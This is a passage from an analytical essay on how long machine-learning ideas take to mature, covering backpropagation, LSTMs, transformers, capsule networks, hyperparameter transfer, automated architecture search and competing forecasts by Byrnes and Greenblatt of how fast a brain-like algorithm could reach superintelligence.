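| State-space models | 2020, HiPPO | 2024, hybrid beats a transformer | 2026, large hybrids | 4 | 2 | Missing ideas and a strong incumbent |

AlexNet appears twice because it was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. The first row counts only plain deep networks. Counting any network trained by backpropagation would include the cheque reader, which would shorten the first interval to 25 years and lengthen the second to 17. State-space models could also be dated earlier, since S4 outperformed other models on long sequences 15 months after HiPPO.

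Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, disputes some of the starting dates. His *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) traces a form of the transformer to networks he published in March 1991. Using that date would lengthen the transformer's first interval from zero to 26 years. But those networks lacked the transformer's softmax, so they are closer to today's linear attention. Schmidhuber also has a personal stake in the credit.

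Outsiders could see convolutional networks and self-play programs working for about two decades before either became powerful, compared with two or three years for transformers and state-space models.

### Which delays better settings would have removed

Suppose each group had known the best settings for its own method from the start, but had no better machines, data or designs. The experiments do not show that this would have produced the much stronger system a decade earlier in any of the six cases. The evidence against a speedup that large is strongest for convolutional networks and weakest for backpropagation.

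Karpathy's modern recipe removed 61% of the 1989 convolutional network's mistakes. That might have led to the cheque reader a little sooner, but it would not have produced AlexNet. Even with the 44-fold efficiency gain of 2012 to 2019, LeCun's workstation would have needed more than 1,300 years to match AlexNet. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that an automated search in 2012 improved on an expert's settings for a three-layer convolutional network, lowering its test error by 3%. AlexNet's lead over the runner-up on ImageNet that year was far larger.

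The evidence on state-space models is nearly as direct, and settings mattered more here, since Orvieto and colleagues rivaled S4 mostly by changing the parametrization and starting values. Fast chips already existed, so someone with the right starting values could probably have matched S4's results on long sequences a few years earlier, perhaps soon after Martin and Cundy showed in 2017 how to run a linear recurrence in parallel. Language was harder because it also required selection, which was a new idea rather than a setting.

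The LSTM has been retuned the most, but all of that retuning started from a version that already had the forget gate, and no choice of settings could have replaced that gate or the later method for unmarked transcripts. Even after those ideas existed, researchers didn't have enough compute. Schmidhuber writes in his history that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper between the LSTM's success with artificial languages in 2001 and Google's translator of 2016.

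Better settings would not have kept the LSTM ahead of the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tuned both and estimate that the LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as the transformer at 2017 budgets. They also found that the LSTM did better without dropout on a large body of web text, although dropout had been essential on the small Penn Treebank, so the best settings for one decade's data can be wrong for the next decade's.

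Nobody has re-run TD-Gammon's method on Go with modern settings, so the evidence on self-play is indirect. But the gap in compute is so large that this hardly matters. A programmer in the mid-1990s who knew everything that made KataGo 50 times as efficient as ELF would still have needed 160,000 years to complete AlphaGo Zero's first run, down from eight million.

AlphaGo also shows that good settings depend on the hardware. Chen and colleagues report that the best settings changed when the program moved from graphics processors to Google's AI chips, and that retuning brought further large gains. The copies that generated training games took only about a quarter of a second a move and needed very different settings from the match version. Four versions of those copies each gained between 129 and 300 Elo points from tuning.

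The transformer's first interval had no delay to remove, but whether its second could have been shorter is harder to judge than it looks. In 2017, 1,000 graphics processors could have trained GPT-3 in about 13 months, at the speed per chip of that year's large translation model. With the Chinchilla correction, they could have trained an equally good model in 100 to 200 days. DeepMind used 5,000 chips for AlphaZero that year, so computers on that scale existed. But someone would have had to write software to spread such a large model over the processors and pay for the run without knowing that it would work. No retuning experiment can show whether anyone would have done so.

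Backpropagation had the longest delay and has the weakest evidence about the cause, because nobody has published a test of the 1986 settings on 2010 hardware. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), also by Schmidhuber, gives MNIST results that support hardware as the explanation. An ordinary network had reached an error of 0.7% and a pretrained one 1.2%, both well above the 0.35% of Cireşan and colleagues' plain networks. But Schmidhuber's longer history notes that Fukushima introduced rectified units in 1969, a year before Linnainmaa's thesis. One of the main fixes for deep networks was therefore published before backpropagation, and it took about 40 years for anyone to show how well the two worked together. Better settings could plausibly have shortened the delay after 1986 by several years, but the experiments don't show how many.

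### Datasets or hardware

If settings explain little of the delay, data might explain more. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind six publicized advances:

| Advance | Algorithm | Its age (years) | Dataset | Its age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
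| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web and news | 0 |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet classifies objects nearly as well as people | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
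| 2015: DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that the key algorithms are often published but go unused until somebody builds a large, high-quality dataset, and that more work on datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

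Six hand-picked cases are a weak basis for that conclusion, and others that don't fit are easy to find. Cireşan and colleagues matched the MNIST record in 2010 on images that LeCun's group had been using by 1998. An LSTM set a speech recognition record in 2013 on recordings that had been available since at least 1997, and AlphaZero trained without a dataset.

The survey's way of matching algorithms to systems also makes the algorithms look old. In five of the six cases (all but NegaScout), the system used only "a variant of" the older algorithm. The survey dates GoogLeNet's algorithm to 1989, although GoogLeNet was a far deeper network than LeCun's and came after rectified units and dropout. It dates datasets by their latest version instead. Watson's documents count as one year old because they had last been updated a year earlier, although they included Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Dating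 algorithms by their earliest version and datasets by their latest would produce a gap in age even if both had developed at the same pace.

The survey's most serious omission is compute. Schmidhuber estimates that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, it became about 4,000 times cheaper in the 18 years between the average algorithm's publication and the breakthrough that used it, but only three or four times cheaper between the average dataset's release and the breakthrough. People also tend to collect huge datasets once computers can process them, so a new dataset may be as much a sign of cheap computing as a cause of progress.

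Hooker (2020) offers a rival explanation in *The Hardware Lottery*, which is that the winning ideas may simply be the ones that suit the available machines and software. Much of the case rests on the "lost decades" of deep learning. The main ingredients existed by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors were badly suited to neural networks, and progress was held up until researchers began using graphics processors made for video games.

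Hooker's account fits more of the six histories. It explains why faster chips led to new records on old digit and speech datasets, and why the transformer, which processes all its tokens at once, displaced the LSTM. It also predicts that Mamba's inventors would have to change its design before it used the chips well.

But suitable chips were not enough. According to Schmidhuber, researchers had run shallow networks on graphics processors in 2004 and convolutional ones in 2006, six years before AlexNet. The ImageNet dataset came out in between, so AlexNet's success can't show whether the chips or the data mattered more. Hardware also can't explain why a convincing demonstration of backpropagation took until 1986, since the computers of 1970 could have run it. The hardware explanation is also hard to refute, because any failed idea might have worked on a machine that nobody built.

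### Why recent ideas look faster

In order of starting date, the six first intervals are 40, 15, 2, 14, 0 and 4 years. The later intervals tend to be shorter, but this does not establish that ideas now mature faster or that the next one will take a few years at most.

But any recent idea that has already matured must have done so quickly, because the slower ones are still unfinished. Suppose that 100 good ideas appear every year and that their maturation times are always spread evenly between zero and 40 years. By 2026, all the ideas from 1980 have matured, after 20 years on average. Of those from 2017, only 22 or 23 have matured, after four and a half years on average. A historian who looked only at the successes would wrongly conclude that ideas now mature more than four times as fast.

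Surveys of breakthroughs in general have the same weakness. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) finds that some new ideas displace their predecessors within months and others take decades. It counts the transformer as displacing the LSTM 20 years after the LSTM's main paper. Its slow examples include the Metropolis algorithm, a 1953 sampling method that others turned into simulated annealing, a widely used optimization method, about 30 years later. But the list consists of breakthroughs that people nominated in interviews, so an idea that never displaced anything could not appear on it.

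Statisticians include unfinished cases by recording a minimum time, such as "at least nine years." To do that here, someone would need a list of the ideas that looked promising in 2017, such as capsule networks, including those that failed.

### Capsule networks

A capsule is a group of units that outputs a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length gives the probability that an object or part of one is in the picture, and its direction describes properties such as position, size and orientation. A capsule for noses, for example, multiplies its output by learned matrices to predict the output of each capsule in the next layer. The network then strengthens the connections whose predictions agree with the actual outputs, a process called routing by agreement.

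Suppose the nose capsule starts with a weight of 0.5 for each of two capsules, face and house. If the dot product of its prediction with the output is 1 for the face and 0 for the house, a softmax changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. A second round with the same dot products changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. In principle, this process assigns each part to the correct whole, so the network can still recognize a face from a new angle.

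Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsules in 2011, and he and two others built the first full capsule network in 2017. The network matched the best results on MNIST with fewer parameters than a comparable convolutional network. Later that year, *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (2017) described capsule networks as a "recent breakthrough".

Capsule networks have not become competitive on ordinary photographs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) gives their best accuracy on ImageNet as 60.07%, compared with 90.88% for the best transformer and 90.02% for the best convolutional network. ResNet-50 had already reached 75.3% in 2015. A later survey, *What comes after transformers?* (2024), also places capsules well behind the best methods on ImageNet. They have found some use in medical imaging, but *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*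 (2025) says earlier capsule networks struggled with complex images with backgrounds and texture.

Hooker uses capsules as an example of an idea that doesn't suit the available chips, and there is good evidence for that. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, where the software depends on a small set of heavily optimized operations. Tools that write programs for new operations were not much help, and after an hour's search one produced code that was eight times too slow even for a standard convolution. The best workaround was to build capsules out of existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary. Computing power was still a problem five years later, when *Mitigating Vanishing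 Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024) limited its networks to 20 capsules because bigger ones needed too much of it.

Faster chips would not have fixed the routing, however. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) tested five routing methods in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* and found that they often did worse than connection strengths set uniformly or at random. Mitterreiter and colleagues then tested 121 network designs. In one with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer stayed active. Capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to nearly the same place whatever the picture showed, so the network wasn't relating parts to wholes. They trace the inactive capsules to a vanishing gradient and conclude that these networks most likely can't scale beyond toy examples.

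Vanishing gradients also held back deep networks in the 1990s, and the fixes turned out to be simple, so that diagnosis alone doesn't rule out a late recovery for capsules. The results on routing are more damaging, because routing was the core insight and capsule networks often do as well or better without it. On balance, capsules look more like a flawed idea than a badly tuned one. Nine years have passed since the first full capsule network, so the first interval for capsules is at least nine years and may never end. Compared with the transformer's interval of zero, that makes 2017 look much less like the start of an era in which ideas matured quickly.

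### What the next idea would inherit

A new idea has real advantages now. Standard software computes gradients, researchers can rent fast chips, and any gradient-based method can use residual connections, normalization and good optimizers. Settings can also carry over, as they did from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that DeepMind had found those settings by Bayesian optimization, a search it didn't have to repeat for AlphaZero.

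Public benchmarks help too, because researchers can use them to show that an unknown method works without first winning a theoretical argument. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace benchmarks to the late 1980s, when the US government, disappointed with the field's results, began to demand measurable progress. They credit benchmarks with much of deep learning's later success, but also argue that rewarding only higher scores discourages exploration, since unfamiliar methods usually score worse at first.

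Some evidence suggests that attention is narrowing. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers and measured how unevenly keywords were used, on a scale where 0 means that all keywords are equally common. The figure had been flat since 1990, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 between 2017 and 2025. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, so the reception of an unusual paper may depend more on luck.

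These measures are crude. They count a researcher working on an unfashionable learning algorithm as part of AI, and Lu and colleagues find that AI produces new ideas faster than other areas of computer science. More people can therefore be trying unusual ideas even while those ideas get a smaller share of the field's attention.

The shared tools probably speed up ideas that suit them and slow down the others. An idea built from large matrix multiplications and trained by gradients could become competitive within months, as the transformer did. One that needs a new kind of operation would first need fast code for it, as state-space models did. If the idea needs a new chip, developing one would take two to three years by Hooker's estimate, and investors would want evidence that the idea works before paying for the chip. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that the benefits of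 a conceptual breakthrough could take many years to arrive, partly because it would have to be fitted to existing hardware and infrastructure.

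## What it would cost engineers to repeat evolution's tuning

A learning algorithm copied from the brain would not automatically come with the settings that evolution tuned over hundreds of millions of years. How much work it would take engineers to replace them depends mostly on how many there are and whether they can be tested on a system much smaller than the full-sized one.

### What evolution could have tuned

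In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only by learning. Such a learner still has a lot built in:

| What evolution could set | Example in animals | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rule | How a connection changes when two neurons are active together | Optimizer |
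| Learning rates and their timing | Sensitive periods, when a young brain learns certain things more easily | Learning-rate schedule |
| Layers and regions | Cortex with three to six layers, divided into about 180 areas | Architecture |
| Which signals reach which region | About 20 kinds of dopamine neurons in the fruit fly, each supplying its own part of a learning center | Separate loss functions for parts of a network |
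| Innate drives | Curiosity, or a baby's attention to faces and voices | Reward function |

The genome is too small to hold much more than rules of this kind. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to 750 megabytes. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, and storing even one byte about each would take 50 gigabytes. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, conclude that the genome must pass on compact rules for forming circuits. Evolution therefore can't have set most of the brain's connections one by one, as training sets the weights of a language model. But 750 megabytes could hold an enormous number of specific rules, so the size of the genome doesn't show whether the brain's learning depends on 20 settings or 20,000.

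### A few settings or many

Byrnes thinks the number is fairly small, because he believes every part of the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm. He points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. That makes sense if one algorithm has different settings in different places, since every intermediate version would also work, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no such series of useful intermediates. He accepts that the 180 areas could have fairly complicated wiring and settings, but doubts that intelligence requires all of them. Some infants recover fully from brain damage, and people born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job.

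*Two subsystems* suggests that general intelligence needs innate curiosity, perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to people, language and technology, and perhaps some signals that help set up the learning network. Curiosity alone might leave an AI studying the shapes of clouds forever. But engineers could make it attend to speech with a program that recognizes human voices, which is easy to build now. They might also be able to switch such drives off after early training. The list omits social instincts because people who lack some of the usual ones can still be highly intelligent.

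Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, expect much more built-in detail. They propose that the brain has many loss functions, which differ between regions and change as an animal grows. A region might first learn to find faces from a crude innate cue, such as two dots above a line. Other signals could then train it to read expressions. Each stage prepares the next, so the animal needs relatively little experience. Even a powerful general-purpose algorithm might not learn what people need to know in the order they need it.

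In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution may have put much of its complexity into these loss functions. His essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types. These are mostly the regions that he and Byrnes think send training signals to the cortex. The finding fits their view, but the same regions also control hunger, body temperature and reflexes, so we can't tell from a count of cell types how many training signals a learner needs.

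Marblestone has adopted Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it, and Byrnes accepts that the steering part is full of specific instincts. They differ mainly in how much they emphasize those instincts' contribution to efficient learning. Byrnes's examples of people with unusual social instincts don't settle how large that contribution is, because those people still have most of the steering part's other signals.

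Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker raise a more basic objection, because they believe that the cortex itself contains innate mental modules. Byrnes replies that some of the brain's wiring appears to be random on a small scale, so anything downstream has to learn what the signals mean. Genetically identical fruit flies, for example, have different connections in their learning center. That is indirect evidence about the human cortex, and Byrnes says that few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

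If many specific signals do matter, engineers might at least be able to keep one optimizer and tune the training signals one by one. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution may have similarly separated the brain's cost functions from its learning algorithm, because improving a shared algorithm helps every region, while changing one region's cost function affects mainly that region.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

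Natural selection gets very little information from each trial. An animal's whole life affects the next generation mainly through the number of surviving offspring, which depends on thousands of genes and a lot of luck. Engineers can inspect a failing system and find the cause, as Glorot and Bengio did with shrinking gradients, whereas evolution could only keep random changes that happened to help.

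Evolution tuned the brain through an immense number of trials. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that the brain's learning algorithms evolved over a couple of hundred million years. At one generation a year, that is 200 million steps in sequence. If each step took engineers two weeks, they would need nearly eight million years to take that many, so they have to learn far more from each step than evolution did.

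Engineers can also copy from neuroscience, as Byrnes expects. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares building AGI to building a flying machine. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds and tested their own designs, without simulating generations of birds.

Copying the brain's settings works better for some than for others. A map of the cortex can show which areas connect, but not their learning rates. Even a rate measured in living tissue might not suit a program with fewer and simpler units. Artificial networks of the same design often need different learning rates if one is wider than another.

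Evolution also tuned a whole animal, including much that an AI doesn't need, such as control of its heart rate. The later steps toward the human brain may have required few changes to the learner. Marblestone told Patel that a tiny number of genes account for the differences between people and chimpanzees, and that much of the human brain's growth came from making more of what a mouse already has. If so, a learner that works at one size might become much more capable when made larger, with little retuning. But Patel cited Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the number of neurons scales better in primate brains than in rodent brains, and Marblestone agreed that some details of the design may have changed too.

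### An illustrative search

Suppose engineers know how a brain-like algorithm works but not its settings, and try random combinations of settings. If a fraction *p* of all combinations is good enough, the chance that *n* tries all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the best 5% of combinations are good enough, 59 tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If only the best 0.1% are good enough, the same chance requires 2,995 tries.

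With 60 machines and two-week runs, the first search takes two weeks. The second takes 50 rounds, or 100 weeks, though 3,000 machines could finish it in two weeks. When each change depends on the result of the last, 25 changes take 50 weeks no matter how many machines are available.

The length and price of a run matter just as much. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* starts from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, which trained for 14 days. By one estimate, giving a brain-like algorithm 30 years of simulated experience would take ten times as much compute, or 140 days at the same speed. Byrnes thinks it plausible that such training would cost less than $10 million. The table uses that figure for the longest run and invented prices for the other two:

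| One run | 59 tries on 60 machines | 2,995 tries on 60 machines | 25 changes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, $1,000 | 1 day, $59,000 | 50 days, $3 million | 25 days, $25,000 |
| 2 weeks, $100,000 | 2 weeks, $5.9 million | 100 weeks, $300 million | 50 weeks, $2.5 million |
| 140 days, $10 million | 20 weeks, $590 million | 19 years, $30 billion | 9.6 years, $250 million |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many changes a brain-like algorithm would need, how long an informative run would take, or whether the best 5% of settings would be good enough. A "machine" means whatever can complete one run, which for the longest runs might be hundreds of chips. The table leaves out the time people spend deciding what to try, which AI agents could shorten. That time mattered a great deal for the LSTM, whose ten main steps took 25 years, whereas ten two-week runs would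 have taken 20 weeks.

How much the settings depend on one another can decide which column applies. Suppose there are ten settings, and half of the tested range works for each. If the engineer can recognize a good combination only when all ten are right, each random try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. But if each setting has a visible effect while the others are still wrong, the engineer can test them separately. Eight random tries for each, or 80 runs, would get all ten right about 96% of the time.

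Greff and colleagues found that an LSTM's settings interacted little, but DeepMind found some of AlphaGo's best settings only by changing several at once.

Engineers would do at least some of their tuning with shorter runs if those gave the same answer as full-length ones. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI might need as few as one or two full runs, plus a great many small studies. He cites GPT-3 as a precedent, because he believes it had a single full run, with settings extrapolated from smaller models.

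### Tuning a small copy

Extrapolating from small networks to large ones can go badly wrong because the best learning rate changes with size. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simple image networks with middle layers of 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The largest network did very badly or failed to train at all when it used the smallest network's best rate.

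This happens because the random starting weights and the changes made in training add up differently. When the weights are random, the positive and negative products that a unit adds up largely cancel, so a sum of *n* products is only about √*n* times as large as a typical product. The usual starting weights correct for this growth. But a training step changes all the weights to suit the same examples, so the changes mostly reinforce one another and their total effect grows in proportion to *n*. In a network 16 times as wide, one step can therefore change the output 16 times as much. Dividing every learning rate by 16 would fix the output, but the input layer would then learn 16 times too slowly, because its changes don't grow with width.

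Yang and colleagues fix this by giving each kind of layer its own rule. With the Adam optimizer, the input layer's learning rate stays the same as the network widens, while the rates for the middle and output layers are divided by the factor by which the width grows. If 0.004 works best throughout a network of width 256, then at width 4,096 the input layer's rate stays at 0.004 and the others drop to 0.00025. The output layer also starts with smaller weights. In a transformer, attention scores are divided by the length of the keys instead of its square root, because queries and keys become correlated during training and the products of their entries stop canceling when summed.

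An engineer can then tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. With the same compute, Yang and colleagues could try five combinations of settings on a translation model with 40 million parameters, or 64 on a copy with a tenth as many parameters. They repeated each search 25 times. The median result was only slightly better with the small copy, at 35.3 BLEU instead of 35.0, but the small copy was much more reliable. A quarter of the searches on the full model ended at 33.6 or below, while at least three quarters of the searches using the small copy reached 35.3 or higher. When they copied settings without the new rules, training failed.

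The saving grows with the size of the final model. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and BERT-large trained with the resulting settings outperformed a well-tuned published version. Each try used about 1/220 of the compute of a full run. At that rate, the 2,995 tries in the example would take as much compute as 14 full runs.

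In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the resulting settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a version they trained with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well overall as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model. The comparison was imperfect because the version with OpenAI's settings mistakenly used an older way of handling word positions, and the tuned one needed more precise arithmetic to keep its training from breaking down.

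### What automated searches have designed

Adjusting settings is the easier part of what evolution did. Automated searches can also change a network's design, but they have mostly started from something people had already made to work.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) used simulated evolution to rewrite the transformer. Each candidate was a short program made of basic operations such as adding, taking a maximum or multiplying matrices. The search repeatedly copied successful programs with random changes and compared how well the copies predicted text after a fixed amount of training. It tested about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each, which would take a single chip a little over three years.

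The search by So and colleagues trained each candidate for at most seven hours and stopped the weaker ones earlier. Training every candidate for the full 24 hours would have taken about 21 times as long. The same saving would cut the 100-week search in the example to about five weeks.

The search needed a working program to start from. When So and colleagues generated random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% failed within five minutes because of numerical instability, so they began with copies of the transformer. Engineers could do the same with a brain-like algorithm that already learned a little, but a search would have almost nothing to improve in an algorithm that didn't yet work.

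Two simple changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of each rectified unit, and the other mixes each attention query, key and value with those of the two preceding tokens. At 537 million parameters, the new design, called Primer, matched the original T5 transformer with 4.2 times less compute, and matched a version with other known improvements with half the compute.

The search also left useless changes in the program, such as multiplying some of its numbers by −1.12. After the search, So and colleagues tested the parts separately and kept only the useful ones. Engineers can read and simplify what a search produces, which evolution cannot do, so even a crude search can give them an idea to use elsewhere.

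Learning rules may seem a poor target for such searches. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that automated design works best for algorithms that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier. Learning algorithms, by contrast, have simple principles but take very long to run.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a partial counterexample in *Nature*. They used an automated search to discover a rule for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. A network took the behavior of a population of game-playing programs as input and produced targets for their predictions. Training adjusted the network so that the programs earned more reward. The resulting rule outperformed hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and worked on games that the search hadn't used. It still relied on backpropagation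 and a human-designed framework, so the search replaced only part of the learning algorithm.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) expects automated methods to go much further, because learned solutions have eventually replaced hand-designed ones throughout the history of machine learning. If the same happens with learning rules, engineers could automate more of a brain-like algorithm's tuning. They would still need a working first version and a way to tell, without much compute, whether a change had improved it.

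### When small-scale tuning fails

Cheap tests help only if their results hold for the full-sized system. Yang and colleagues found several cases in which they don't, even for transformers:

| Setting or difference | Does the small model's result carry over? |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, for a wider network | Yes |
| Dropout and other regularization | No, because the right amount also depends on how much data there is |
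| Scale of the starting weights, for a deeper network | Not well |
| Settings in general, for a deeper transformer that normalizes after each block | No |
| Settings in general, for different data or a different task | Possibly not |

The small model also can't be too small. For language models, Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least about 256, four layers, batches of 32 texts with 128 tokens each, and 5,000 training steps.

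Small-scale tests of design changes can be misleading in the same way. One of Primer's changes made the attention part of the network narrower and the rest wider. It helped dramatically at about 35 million parameters, but So and colleagues dropped it because it helped less in larger models. The error behind the Chinchilla correction did almost no harm in small runs.

A brain-like algorithm that didn't learn through gradients would also need its own rules for copying settings, because the existing rules come from calculations about networks trained with gradients. Yang and colleagues can't fully explain why their method works. The best settings stop changing at a modest width, while performance keeps improving as the network grows, and they don't know where else to expect that convenient combination.

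Developmental timing would probably be the hardest thing to test quickly. If an innate drive to listen to speech helps only after years of simulated experience, engineers can't measure its value in a run that covers three simulated months. They might avoid the problem by supplying well-chosen lessons instead of drives. But if they had to test five developmental settings, each needing a 140-day run and depending on the choice before it, the tests would take almost two years.

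## How long a brain-like breakthrough would take to mature

Byrnes expects the tuning of a brain-like algorithm to take a few years at most, and expects engineers to finish most of it before many people are paying attention. His estimates cover different stretches of the work:

| Stretch of work | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| From now to superintelligent brain-like AI | probably 5 to 25 years |
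| Implementing, debugging, speeding up and training an algorithm that someone has fully specified | "only a couple years" |
| From the first impressive result to ASI | 0 to 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 years |
| One training run, from random values to adult human level | a couple of weeks |

The first two rows come from *Two subsystems* and the other two from *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes presents the figures as guesses and says the first could be less than five years or more than 25. By these estimates, most of the wait is for someone to discover the algorithm.

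Thirty person-years over two years is the work of 15 people. Byrnes compares his estimate with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence. By his reading, crossing the same gap in that scenario takes millions of person-years, tens of thousands of times his own upper figure.

### When his clock starts

Byrnes counts a new method as impressive only if it helps with AI research or bioweapons research, opens up huge commercial opportunities, or is visibly intelligent. Beating a few benchmarks isn't enough. His example of a method that falls short is probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. It holds some records and has some commercial uses, but most AI researchers ignore it. He expects the algorithms that become ASI to look about as marginal until shortly beforehand, even if some company is already using them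 profitably in robots.

The long first intervals in the historical record therefore don't refute him. Backpropagation's 40 years would fit his account, because he expects researchers to spend years on toy models that outsiders find dull. He expects much of the engineering to happen in that period too, arguing that nobody would put up with a year-long training run if a few months of work on efficiency could make it much shorter.

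Even a long second interval wouldn't clearly count against Byrnes's forecast. AT&T's cheque reader beat its commercial rivals 17 years before AlexNet, but it was a niche product, so he might not start counting until 2012. This makes his forecast hard to test against history, because a later starting point always shortens the interval. Language models also push the starting point later. A new method has to do something they can't before it impresses anyone, so the more they can do, the closer to ASI it must be by that point.

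Byrnes doubts that outsiders would see much of the last stage of development either. If training is cheap, developers don't need early revenue to pay for it. Their engineers might do better to improve the current model than to prepare it for customers, so ASI could arrive while the developers are still testing.

### Why he expects so little work

His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, which has evolved little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. By analogy, engineers wouldn't have to adapt a brain-like AI to industrial design or robotics, because it could learn those subjects for itself.

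Byrnes also thinks, as in his analogy with AlphaZero, that most of the work of reaching superintelligence is getting to human level. Language models acquire human abilities quickly by imitating text, but he expects them to struggle beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text could do the same. He argues that any fault that kept a brain-like learner from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language and doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or let many copies share what they learn.

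Cheap training runs are also part of the argument. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could reach human level with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, ten H100s would finish the run in about two months, and 40 would finish in two weeks. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $40,000. Two years would leave time for 52 two-week runs in a row, with many others alongside them.

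The two-week figure also depends on how fast the AI can gather experience. Byrnes assumes that it would learn more than 100 times as fast as a person, partly because copies could have different experiences at once and pool the results. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of experience would take 73 days. To finish in two weeks, the AI would have to learn about 520 times as fast as a person, unless it needed much less experience. Such a speedup may be possible for reading or for practice in a simulator, but it would be harder for skills that depend on slow events in the real world.

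Much of what a brain-like method would need already exists. Byrnes points out that the five years from the first large language models to GPT-4 included time spent building huge data centers and training a large workforce in machine learning, parallel computing and hardware acceleration. A new method could use both immediately. Once researchers understood the algorithm in outline, they could also draw on what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers about the brain's details.

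No one has yet figured out from these papers how the cortex works. Byrnes says there are dozens of theories about what its layers do, and they all disagree. His argument therefore works only if the outline would make the literature much more useful than it is now, by showing which details matter. He is also less sure about the innate drives that would guide the learner. He writes that a competent researcher might get them right after a couple of tries, or that they might be very hard.

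Finally, Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but still hold it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one himself.

### Greenblatt's bottleneck

Greenblatt expects a brain-like breakthrough to take a while to mature because the first working version would be much less efficient than the brain. He expects it to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, although it would already be better than people at some particular tasks. Engineers would then have to find the improvements that make it as efficient as the brain.

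If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP is right for an efficient version, one that is 1,000 times less efficient would need about as much compute as GPT-4 did. A large company could afford that but a few people in a basement couldn't, so Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. People would have warning, and the first developers would be the ones with the most chips.

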